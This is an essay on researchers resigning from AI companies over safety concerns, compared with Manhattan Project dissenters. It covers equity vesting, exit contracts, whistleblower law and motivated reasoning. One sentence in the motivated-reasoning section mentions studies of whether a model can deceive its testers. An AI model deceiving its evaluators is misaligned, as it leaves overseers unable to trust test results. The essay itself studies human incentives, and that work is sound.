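Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. The 27-year-old British researcher had spent about three years, most of them at OpenAI, working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. He believed that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were trying to build the technology first.

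Coxon left Anthropic after four months. In *Scoop*, an interview published the next day (Mills, 2026), he said that employees have to stay for six months before any of their stock vests, so he kept none of his Anthropic equity. He said that he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's valuation. When Mills wrote, Coxon's post already had more than 115 million views, whereas Rotblat could not explain himself at his farewell party.

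Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what a company under pressure to race would do next. Rotblat left because his original reason for working on the bomb had disappeared. Coxon's decision is harder to judge because he left over something he expected to happen, and nobody can yet check whether he was right.

Coxon's sacrifice was also incomplete, because he still owned equity in OpenAI. He has not said how much. According to NDTV, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him at Stanford University why he had not given it up. "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," Coxon replied. He said he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything. Reich suggested that giving it away would make him more credible, and Coxon agreed but did not offer to do it.

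The conversation took place on 9 November. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP interview, Coxon changed his position a few days later, after people mocked him online. He promised to donate the full value of his shares to AI safety organisations, though he did not say which. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, also lists the pledge. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, so it may be a while before anyone can see whether he keeps it.

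A reasonable answer to Reich's question about credibility is that Coxon was arguing against his own financial interest. He wants governments to slow AI companies down, which would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI shares. If anything, this makes his warning more believable. A cynic might reply that frightening claims about AI also advertise how powerful it is, but Coxon would have waited another two months if he had mainly wanted to profit from Anthropic's valuation.

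At Stanford, Coxon also said he was not sure he had been right to leave. He thought he might have had more influence by staying and doing safety research, and he did not rule out going back. He has had to work out an account of his decision in public, whereas Rotblat had forty years to settle on his. But Coxon had not changed his mind about the danger, and ten days later he was at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters against systems that build their own successors. He told AFP that he planned to work for a non-profit and that only political action would slow the companies down.

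Two senior colleagues agreed with much of Coxon's warning and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. They may believe that they can do more good from inside, as Coxon came to suspect. Money could be another reason, but their public statements don't show which matters more.

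Others had left earlier in the year. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He did not say exactly why, but wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. That week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI, citing in a New York Times essay her deep reservations about its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Hitzig clearly left in dissent, and Sharma probably did. Entrepreneur also mentions two xAI co-founders who quit within 24 hours of each other, but it gives no moral reason for either, so they do not belong on the list of dissenters.

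### What a vesting schedule does to the decision

An invented example shows how much the date of a resignation can matter. Suppose a company grants a new researcher shares worth $4 million, which vest monthly over four years with a six-month cliff. From the sixth month on, the sum is:

value of vested shares = value of grant × months worked ÷ 48

Each month is worth about $83,000. If she leaves after five months, she keeps nothing. At six months she owns $500,000, and at seven about $583,000. If she were in Coxon's position, with four months behind her, she would give up half a million dollars that she could have had by keeping quiet for about eight more weeks.

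If the share price rises tenfold after she joins, every amount is ten times larger, because the number of shares stays the same.

| She leaves after | Keeps at the original price | Gives up | Keeps after a tenfold rise | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | nothing | $4 million | nothing | $40 million |
| 7 months | $583,000 | $3.4 million | $5.8 million | $34.2 million |
| 24 months | $2 million | $2 million | $20 million | $20 million |
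| 36 months | $3 million | $1 million | $30 million | $10 million |

These figures are before tax and assume that no exit contract puts conditions on what she keeps. If the grant were options to buy shares at their price on the day she joined, seven months of them would be worth nothing at first and $5.25 million after the rise. A tenfold rise is modest by Anthropic's recent standards, since the shares under options it granted in 2024 have risen more than sixtyfold.

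The rise gives her more reason to stay but also makes it easier to leave. If her salary is $500,000, another month of work at the original share price brings her about $125,000 in salary and shares. After the rise, the same month brings her $875,000, so resigning becomes seven times as expensive. But if she has been there for two years, she already owns $20 million, or forty years of salary. She can afford to leave, and may not care much about another $875,000.

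A new recruit has little of this freedom. After five months she has the same $40 million still to vest and no vested shares to live on. The schedule therefore puts the most pressure on recent arrivals, who may also be the most likely to notice things that their colleagues have stopped questioning. After four years, an employee has vested all of the first grant, though companies often give further grants to people they want to keep.

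Nothing like this happened to the physicists. On his salary of $950 a month, Szilard would have earned $1,900 more by leaving after seven months than after five, and he would have kept everything he had already earned. Mills notes that other AI researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, did so after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. One would expect this, since leaving earlier would have meant losing unvested stock.

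### Whether a stock-market listing makes leaving easier

Vested shares in a private company can't be used to pay living expenses. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months because he thought the AI companies were hugely overvalued, but still held $700,000 of its equity. Ho objected to the price, so his departure wasn't dissent, but a researcher who left for moral reasons could easily end up in the same position.

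A listing lets such people sell, though only gradually. The first stages of the release schedule, which Financial Express reported from the prospectus, cover former employees as well as current ones, so a researcher doesn't have to stay to sell what she already owns. If she held $20 million in vested shares, the 10 percent she could sell on the first day would bring her $2 million before tax, or four years' salary. She could then take a much lower-paid job at a non-profit, or no job at all.

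This was not new for many long-serving staff, since Anthropic had already offered to buy some of their shares in 2025. Even after the listing, employees who resign still forfeit their unvested shares. If anything, a public price makes that loss harder to ignore, because they can look up its value every morning.

The share price can also fall. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, puts the company's value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion nine days after the listing. These figures probably exaggerate the fall, because the first seems to include shares that staff have yet to acquire. AFP gave $1.3 trillion for the same day, which would make the fall no more than about a quarter.

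Staff at other AI companies have had a similar experience. In *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, Pau notes that shares in the chip maker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after it listed, hurting employees who had kept theirs. A falling share price reduces what a researcher forfeits by leaving, but also the savings that would let her leave. The first effect is likely to be larger for a recent recruit with few vested shares.

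Palazzolo raised the question on the day of the listing in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* It is too early to answer it, but there are some hints. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* relays a report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that large financial rewards would make it harder to keep staff who were committed to its mission. Interviewers at the company reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One anonymous candidate said they would not be happy, though nobody has verified the account.

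The behaviour of early employees suggests that people do not always leave when they can afford to. Weinberg reports that many early employees have grown increasingly alarmed about AI, and that some, including Nicholas Joseph, who is responsible for training Anthropic's model, signed a petition in July asking the American government to help pace its development. On a four-year schedule, anyone who joined in 2021 would have vested their whole first grant by the end of 2025. Some of the signers could probably have afforded to leave, but they chose to raise the alarm from inside.

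A wave of resignations in 2027 would be hard to interpret, because people who suddenly have $10 million also leave to start companies, look after their children or take time off. The timing of resignations over safety would be more informative than their total. If they clustered just after vesting dates, or after the annual results, when staff can sell more of their shares, that would suggest that some people had already formed their objections but waited for the money before leaving.

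## Speaking out: military secrecy and company contracts

People who resign can warn others only if they can explain why they left. Rotblat was ordered to hide his reasons when he left Los Alamos, while Coxon shared his with millions of people. Wartime secrecy rules controlled what the physicists could say, and they could go to prison for breaking them. AI researchers work under contracts that their employers write, and those who break one are more likely to lose a job or money than to go to prison.

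### The wartime rules

Groves's main rule was compartmentalization, under which each worker learned only what the task required. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, coloured badges showed how much a person could know. Construction workers and junior engineers usually wore red or blue badges, while senior scientists wore white ones, which at Los Alamos let them attend Oppenheimer's lectures on the project's progress. Most of the scientists would have preferred to discuss everything freely. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, Wellerstein describes a memo in which Oppenheimer looked for a compromise between their wishes and Groves's.

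Every worker signed a promise of silence, according to the Nuclear Museum. Scientists in Chicago lived in an ordinary city but could not tell their spouses what they were making. The only exception mentioned in the Department of Energy's *Life at the Met Lab* is Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory. He got his wife a security clearance because he liked to talk problems over with her. From December 1943, censors at Los Alamos read all personal mail. If a scientist had gone to a newspaper, it probably would not have printed the story, since the Office of Censorship had asked editors in June 1943 not to mention atomic energy.

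The Espionage Act backed these rules. It allowed up to ten years in prison for passing defence secrets to someone with no right to them, and death for passing them to the enemy in wartime. The army's usual response was much milder. According to the project's official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), an employee who broke the rules normally got a reprimand, a reminder of the Act and a warning not to do it again. The army's historians thought people kept quiet mainly out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. Agents handled more than 1,500 cases of secret information reaching the wrong people, or about one for every 320 people who ever worked on the project.

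Security officers treated suspected spies more harshly. When Soviet agents approached physicists at Berkeley in 1943, the officers watched the physicists and, where possible, had them drafted and posted away from sensitive work. The project also dismissed several Chicago employees in 1944 on suspicion of passing secrets, according to the Department of Energy. Scientists with moral objections had broken no rule, but security staff could easily mistake them for spies, as they did with Rotblat.

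### The Franck Report

As far as anyone knows, nobody on the project publicly raised a moral objection before Hiroshima. Worried scientists tried to reach the people in charge, and *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes several attempts. In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider sharing the technology with other countries, including the Soviet Union, as a first step towards controlling it. Churchill angrily refused. Einstein then suggested writing directly to leading scientists abroad, but Bohr thought they should obey the security rules.

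Szilard wrote a memo for Roosevelt in March 1945 and asked Einstein to help him get an appointment. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then tried to see President Truman but instead got a meeting with James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Byrnes refused to show Truman the memo, according to the Nuclear Museum.

A more formal route opened on 2 June, when Compton told his staff about the Interim Committee, which the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had set up to advise on atomic energy. Seven people at the Metallurgical Laboratory, led by the German refugee physicist James Franck, wrote a report for the committee in little more than a week. Szilard and Seaborg were among the seven, and the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the text.

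In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists in other countries already understood the basic physics. The country could not corner the world's uranium either, and having more bombs than an enemy would not make it safe, because a surprise attack on its crowded cities could do enormous damage. They concluded that the remaining option was international control, which required trust, and that nobody would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning.

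The committee therefore proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, as the Allies called themselves. If Japan still fought on, America could use the bomb with the approval of its allies and its own public, perhaps after an ultimatum. For readers who thought international control was hopeless, the committee argued that an arms race would start as soon as the world knew that the bomb worked, so America should delay that moment while it built up its stockpile. It wrote that this held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". Most of the report is about American security, and a reader could accept nearly all of it without moral unease about killing Japanese civilians.

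The report also came too late. By Byers's account, the Interim Committee had agreed on 1 June to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, and Compton does not seem to have told his staff. He sent the report to Stimson on 12 June with a covering memo claiming that it had overlooked two considerations. Byers says the report had discussed both, and she thinks he meant to blunt its effect. The Interim Committee's four scientific advisers, Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, then considered the report. Four days later they advised that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", though they told Stimson that their colleagues disagreed about it. The seven scientists who wrote the report had only one official route to the government, through Compton, who thought they were wrong.

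When Rabinowitch asked for permission to publish the Franck Report in 1946, army censors ordered eight changes. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the versions and found that several of the cuts protected no technical secret. The censors had inked over one sentence so heavily that he could read it only in an original copy. It expressed the committee's fear that an unannounced attack might make other countries see America as "a nascent Germany", though he is not certain about the word "nascent".

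### Szilard's petition

Szilard next made an openly moral appeal. The first version of his petition, dated 3 July 1945, asked the President not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war. It collected 59 signatures at Chicago, but according to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard never submitted it. He rewrote it to attract more support.

The next day he sent copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In the accompanying letter, Szilard (1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter*) admitted that the petition might change nothing but wanted scientists to go on record. He pointed out that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although a German who protested risked prison or death. He wrote that he and his colleagues ran no such risk, though they might annoy the people in charge.

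He was probably too confident. On the same day, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asking what Szilard had discussed with him in Washington in 1943. Dannen (1995), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, points out that if Szilard had revealed anything secret, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard had been so careful about security that he was almost rude, and had mostly worried about an arms race.

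The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first atomic test. It was more moderate than the first version. The signers accepted that atomic bombs might be an effective way to end the war. They asked Truman not to use them unless America had published its detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

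Seventy people at Chicago signed the petition, including Szilard. They ranged from a division director to research assistants and a technician, and two were enlisted soldiers petitioning their commander-in-chief. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed. The others may have felt that they had already made their case.

In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest counted the signatures again decades later. He had signed at Oak Ridge as a young chemist at the Clinton Laboratories, and was annoyed that most accounts mentioned only Chicago. He found about 150 names, with 67 on the Chicago version, 18 on a version dated 13 July, and at least 67 at Oak Ridge, where the staff had written their own statement asking for a demonstration. Gest cites an account in which a colonel reprimanded Wigner, who had brought a copy to Oak Ridge, and the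 army stopped people from circulating it further. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to pass it around.

Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the President, but his colleagues persuaded him to use official channels, which proved slow. He gave it to Compton on 19 July, and Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves. Nichols sent it to Groves on 25 July, the day the army issued the order to drop the bomb. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima. Truman was still abroad and never saw it.

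A War Department captain, Gordon Arneson, explained why in a memo the following year. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been able to express their views through the four advisers. Those advisers had rejected the Franck Report. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, got a meeting with Truman at the White House when he disagreed with the Interim Committee's advice, but Truman did not open the written objections of 150 scientists.

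After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition. The army reclassified it as secret, and when he asked why, an officer guessed that Groves did not want readers to think there had been dissension in the project. The petition stayed secret until 1958.

In lists from late 1945 and 1946, the Army sorted the Chicago signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date each had left the project. Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks officials used the lists to punish signers. That is possible, but the laboratory was shrinking anyway, so the departure dates do not prove that anyone lost a job for signing.

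### The poll at Chicago

In July, at Compton's suggestion, the chemist Farrington Daniels polled scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory on how to use the bomb. He gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to people individually and then returned every copy for him to destroy. Each voter put a number in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these results:

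| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring Japan's surrender fastest, at the least cost in American military lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
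| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels dated the vote to Thursday 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday. The mistake matters a little because a vote on the previous Thursday would have come before the first test, when nobody could be sure the bomb would work.

Officials and petitioners drew opposite conclusions from the same numbers. Nichols combined the first two options and told Groves that most of the scientists supported the army's plans. Gest combines the second and third and finds that 72 percent wanted a demonstration and a second chance for Japan. How to read the poll depends on what the 69 people in the largest group understood by "a military demonstration in Japan". Some may have imagined a bomb on a naval base, and others one on a city. But they all chose an option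 that gave Japan a new chance to surrender before full use, and America bombed Nagasaki three days after Hiroshima. Nichols therefore overstated support for the plan when he counted them in favor of it.

The poll also helps show how large a minority signed the petition. Daniels estimated that the 150 voters were about two-thirds of the academic staff he had set out to poll, which implies about 225 people. The 70 signers would be 31 percent of that group, though a few were technicians or worked elsewhere and may not belong in it.

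### Why Chicago objected more than Los Alamos

The scientists at Chicago had more time to think than those at Los Alamos. By autumn 1944 the reactors at Hanford were starting up and needed little more help from Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory. In February 1945 Groves restricted the laboratory mainly to supporting Hanford and Los Alamos, and by March most of its divisions had lost at least a fifth of their staff. Morale was poor. Los Alamos was rushing to finish the bomb in the same months, and Byers notes that few people there asked whether they should continue. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist there, later said that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

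Chicago's scientists also had less to lose, since many could expect to leave the project soon. A superior's displeasure probably worried them less than it would have worried someone in the middle of an important job. Some may have resented DuPont and the army for taking over their work, though that would not make their arguments wrong.

Security rules still limited discussion among the scientists. The army ordered the staff to meet only in twos and threes. Younger scientists held seminars anyway, but one of them, John Simpson, recalled not knowing that Franck and Szilard were discussing the same questions. Compartmentalization had kept the junior and senior critics apart for a time.

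Oppenheimer's influence at Los Alamos was also part of the explanation, but the director's opinion cannot account for the whole difference. Compton favoured using the bomb too, yet he forwarded documents he disagreed with and suggested the poll. Oak Ridge fits the same pattern, because some of its scientists, including Gest, had been transferred from Chicago.

Teller gave his reasons for not signing Szilard's petition in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945). He wrote that he had "no hope" of clearing his conscience and had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. If Szilard convinced him that the work was wrong, he would quit rather than protest. But he thought that using the bomb in combat might persuade people that another war would be fatal. He also denied that happening to work out the weapon gave scientists a special say over its use, and he wanted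 the public to decide once it knew the facts. The public could learn those facts only after the government had used the bomb, which weakens his argument.

Teller later said he regretted following Oppenheimer's advice not to circulate the petition. Gest notes that the historian Martin Sherwin doubted that the two men had ever disagreed about it.

### Contracts and the OpenAI exit agreements

New staff at AI companies normally sign a confidentiality agreement that covers, for example, unreleased models, training methods and business plans, and still binds them after they leave. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. Under such a clause, a former safety researcher could describe what her old company had published about safety but could not call it inadequate.

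Until May 2024, OpenAI attached a clause like this to equity its staff already owned. Departing employees risked losing their vested equity if they refused to sign the company's exit papers or later criticised it. The researcher in the earlier vesting example, leaving after two years with $20 million in vested shares, would have had to promise never to criticise OpenAI to be sure of keeping them.

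Vox revealed the terms and then published details from leaked documents. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, some employees had only a week to decide, and most signed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to take back equity. The leaked documents reportedly included provisions that he and other senior executives had signed, though he may not have read them closely.

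Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024. He told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose it. A physicist who spoke out risked prosecution, whereas Kokotajlo would have broken no law by criticising OpenAI but had to risk his equity to stay free to do so.

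Within days of the first report, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clauses from its exit papers, released most former employees from theirs, and said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. So Kokotajlo's refusal does not seem to have cost him the money, though he could not have known that when he refused. Under the old terms, Coxon could have put his OpenAI equity at risk when he attacked the company in September 2026.

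### Letters from AI employees

On 4 June 2024, in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, Burga (2024) reported on an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its 13 signers, including Kokotajlo, asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to silence concerns about risk and to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

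Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI staff, and six of those 11 were anonymous. Only four still worked there, and all four withheld their names. OpenAI had more than 770 employees by then, so the four were at most about half a percent of its staff.

Two years later, in July 2026, a much larger group of more than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", the letter asking the American government to help pace AI development. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed it. If OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory each employ about as many people as Anthropic (5,300), which is a guess, 1,100 signers would be about 7 percent of the three workforces combined.

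That is a much smaller share than at Chicago, but the comparison understates dissent among AI researchers because the companies' totals include sales, legal and office staff, while the estimate of 225 for Chicago covers only academic staff. If half of the AI employees do technical work and most of the signers came from that half, the share among technical staff is roughly double.

Companies that employed many of the signers also endorsed the letter. That lowers the risk of signing, but dissent does not have to be risky. A researcher who signs because she believes her own company's next model should wait is acting on a moral objection to her own work, even if her chief executive agrees, whereas one who objects only to rival companies' recklessness is not. The list of names doesn't show why each person signed, so the 1,100 signatures are better evidence of widespread concern about AI than of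 1,100 acts of dissent.

Endorsing the letter also required little of the companies, because it asked the government to act and they could keep training models in the meantime. Szilard's petition also appealed to the government, but it clearly did not represent the army's position.

In September 2026, a few of Anthropic's thousands of employees publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns. They look much more like dissenters than people who only signed the letter, because they were backing a man who had just said that their employer was acting irresponsibly.

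### Disputes inside the companies

Staff also opposed particular decisions by their employers. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry after some researchers publicly criticised the group. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and a bill on independent audits in California.

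Curi attributes this influence to the scarcity of top researchers. Competition for them has pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also let their staff post fairly freely on X. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep their best people. Groves had a similar problem when he gave up on putting the scientists in uniform.

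The employees may be claiming too much credit. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company ultimately based its policies on what it saw in its own technology. Curi also reports that executives were responding to a political backlash and had come to see some regulation as inevitable. The company might therefore have supported the bills without pressure from its researchers.

On 1 October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The podcast host Rob Wiblin named them as the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. He said that they were dismissed in separate, simultaneous meetings and that the company gave each a different, weak reason. OpenAI later spoke of a larger breach of trust but would not specify what it was. Wiblin cited a Wall Street Journal report that the firings began with an investigation into leaks.

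Wiblin wants outsiders to put more pressure on AI companies, so he was unlikely to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt. Outsiders don't know what the three did, so they can't tell whether they were dissenters, had been careless with documents, or had done nothing wrong. Even without knowing, a researcher who has seen three people on safety work lose their jobs in one afternoon may hesitate to talk to anyone outside the company.

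Anthropic had a different kind of dispute, over a draft federal law it had circulated privately. The draft would have let the government halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and each order would have lapsed after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws. Wiblin complained that staff and outsiders could hardly object to a proposal they had not seen. After heavy criticism, Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. Wiblin urged employees to keep pressing, because he thought the promised changes still left the states unable to stop a dangerous model.

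### What whistleblower law covers

The signers of the 2024 letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did little for them, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signers was legal. This is still largely true in the United States. California protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or to a manager. Federal law protects people who report securities fraud, and now that Anthropic is a listed company, its staff have further protection for reporting that it has deceived shareholders. These federal protections could help a researcher whose company lied to investors about safety, but not one whose company described a dangerous plan honestly and went ahead with it.

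California filled part of the gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Contracts cannot remove this protection, and large developers must provide an anonymous channel for reports.

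The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A researcher who trains the models probably falls outside it, even if she understands the danger best. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not disclosures to journalists or posts on X. Anthropic's draft would have largely overridden the act, along with other state laws, though it is unclear whether the whistleblower rules would also have been overridden.

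Britain's law is broader in one respect, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998, workers in any job can report a danger to health or safety, and a contract can't stop them. The act also protects some disclosures to the press, but only under strict conditions, and a worker who doesn't meet them may have no protection. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act, and they also allow public disclosure in limited circumstances.

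These laws mainly forbid employers from retaliating. They generally do not compensate someone who resigns in protest for the equity that would have vested if she had stayed.

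## Changing one's mind: whether money alters belief or only behaviour

Contracts and unvested shares give a worried researcher reasons to keep quiet or stay in her job. Money might also make her less worried in the first place. A researcher who hides her doubts knows that she has them, but if her shares have nudged her towards thinking the danger is small, she can sincerely say that she stays because the work is safe.

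Such a nudge would be an example of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one would like to be true. It doesn't require lying. She might read two studies of whether a model can deceive its testers, one alarming and one reassuring, then spend an afternoon looking for mistakes in the alarming one and ten minutes on the other. The mistakes she finds may be real, but her view of the evidence would still be skewed.

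### Four explanations for what insiders believe

If people inside AI companies turned out to be calmer about the danger than people outside, one explanation would be that their financial incentive led to motivated reasoning. But calm people may also be more likely to take the job, and worried people more likely to quit. This selection effect would make insiders calmer on average without anyone changing their mind. Insiders also see unreleased models and test results, so they might be calmer because they are better informed. And people tend to pick up the views of their profession and of colleagues they like, whether or not they own shares.

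A selection effect can look like a change of mind. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 80 put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and 20 put it at 30 percent. The average is 10 percent. If half of the worried group resign, the average among those who remain drops to 7.8 percent. Somebody who surveyed the company before and after might conclude that its rising share price had made the staff less worried, even though nobody had changed their mind.

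The explanations do make different predictions about a single researcher's estimate of the danger:

| Explanation | What should happen to her estimate |
|---|---|
| Incentive | It falls after she receives shares, and falls further as they gain value |
| Selection effect | It stays where it was before she joined |
| Better information | It moves when she sees new evidence, and an outsider who saw the same evidence would move too |
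| Loyalty or professional identity | It drifts towards her colleagues' views, even if she owns no shares |

In practice, it is hard to tell whether money or evidence changed a researcher's mind. Anthropic's share price rose while its models became more capable, so a researcher whose estimate changed in 2026 could have been responding to the money, the models or both.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median answer put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, at 5 percent. But no survey seems to have recorded who owned equity and what they believed before they took the job. Without that, even a large gap between the answers of company and university researchers would fit all four explanations. University researchers aren't a neutral comparison group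 either. Some take company funding or hope for a company job, and others may resent rivals who have far more computing power.

Experiments get round part of this problem, because the experimenter decides by chance who gets a side or a stake.

### What taking a side does to judgement

In the classic experiment, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) asked pairs of people to settle a motorcyclist's $100,000 claim against a car driver. The economist David Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the procedure. Both people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read them. They had half an hour to agree on a payment, and delay cost both of them money. If they failed to agree, the payment was set at the real judge's award of $30,560.

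Before negotiating, each person guessed the judge's award and said what a neutral outsider would think fair. Some pairs found out which side they were on before they read the testimony and others only afterwards. The pairs who knew their side while reading disagreed much more on both questions. According to Autor's notes, the likely reason is that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to shift an unbiased estimate they have already made.

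*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022), a later study of debaters, described the effect as large, at roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the original experiment and found an effect about half that size. The bias seems real, but the first estimate was probably too high.

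The experiment involved very little money. Every $10,000 in the story was worth one real dollar, and a guess within $5,000 of the judge's award earned a one-dollar bonus. The result is therefore a poor guide to the effect of $20 million, though it does show that people need hardly any reward to become biased. For AI researchers, the timing may matter more. A researcher who had spent years thinking about the danger before she joined a company would be like the participants who read the testimony first, and her estimate should be less biased than that of a recruit who first encountered the subject at work.

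*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports the same bias outside the laboratory, in a study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Autor's notes question that study because negotiators may say self-serving things as a tactic without believing them.

Writing down the weaknesses in one's own case can reduce the bias, at least in the laboratory. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students, who played for points towards their course grade. In 26 pairs, the two sides' guesses at the judge's award were $21,783 apart on average, and 35 percent of pairs failed to settle. The other 23 pairs listed their weaknesses first. Their guesses were $4,676 apart on average, and 4 percent failed to settle.

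Warning people about the bias did not work. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers told participants about it, and the participants expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Some AI researchers know a good deal about the psychology of bias, but they can still engage in motivated reasoning.

People lean towards the side they are assigned even when they aren't paid. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise with 391 students at two leading American law schools. He randomly assigned them to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as the judge in a mock Supreme Court case. Afterwards they predicted, anonymously, who would win the real case. More than half of the students who had argued for the government thought it would win, against fewer than a fifth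 of those who had argued for the defendant, with the judges in between. Most had first seen the case less than an hour earlier. Reminding some of them that they were now neutral observers made no detectable difference.

Spamann avoids calling this bias "motivated reasoning" because it outlasts the role, and former advocates no longer have a reason to want their side to win. He prefers explanations in which people build a coherent story around their side and then can't easily take it apart. If he is right, a researcher who sold her shares or left the company would not regain her neutrality, at least not straight away. He also notes that practising lawyers overrate their own cases, but they chose which side to work for, so that could be a selection effect.

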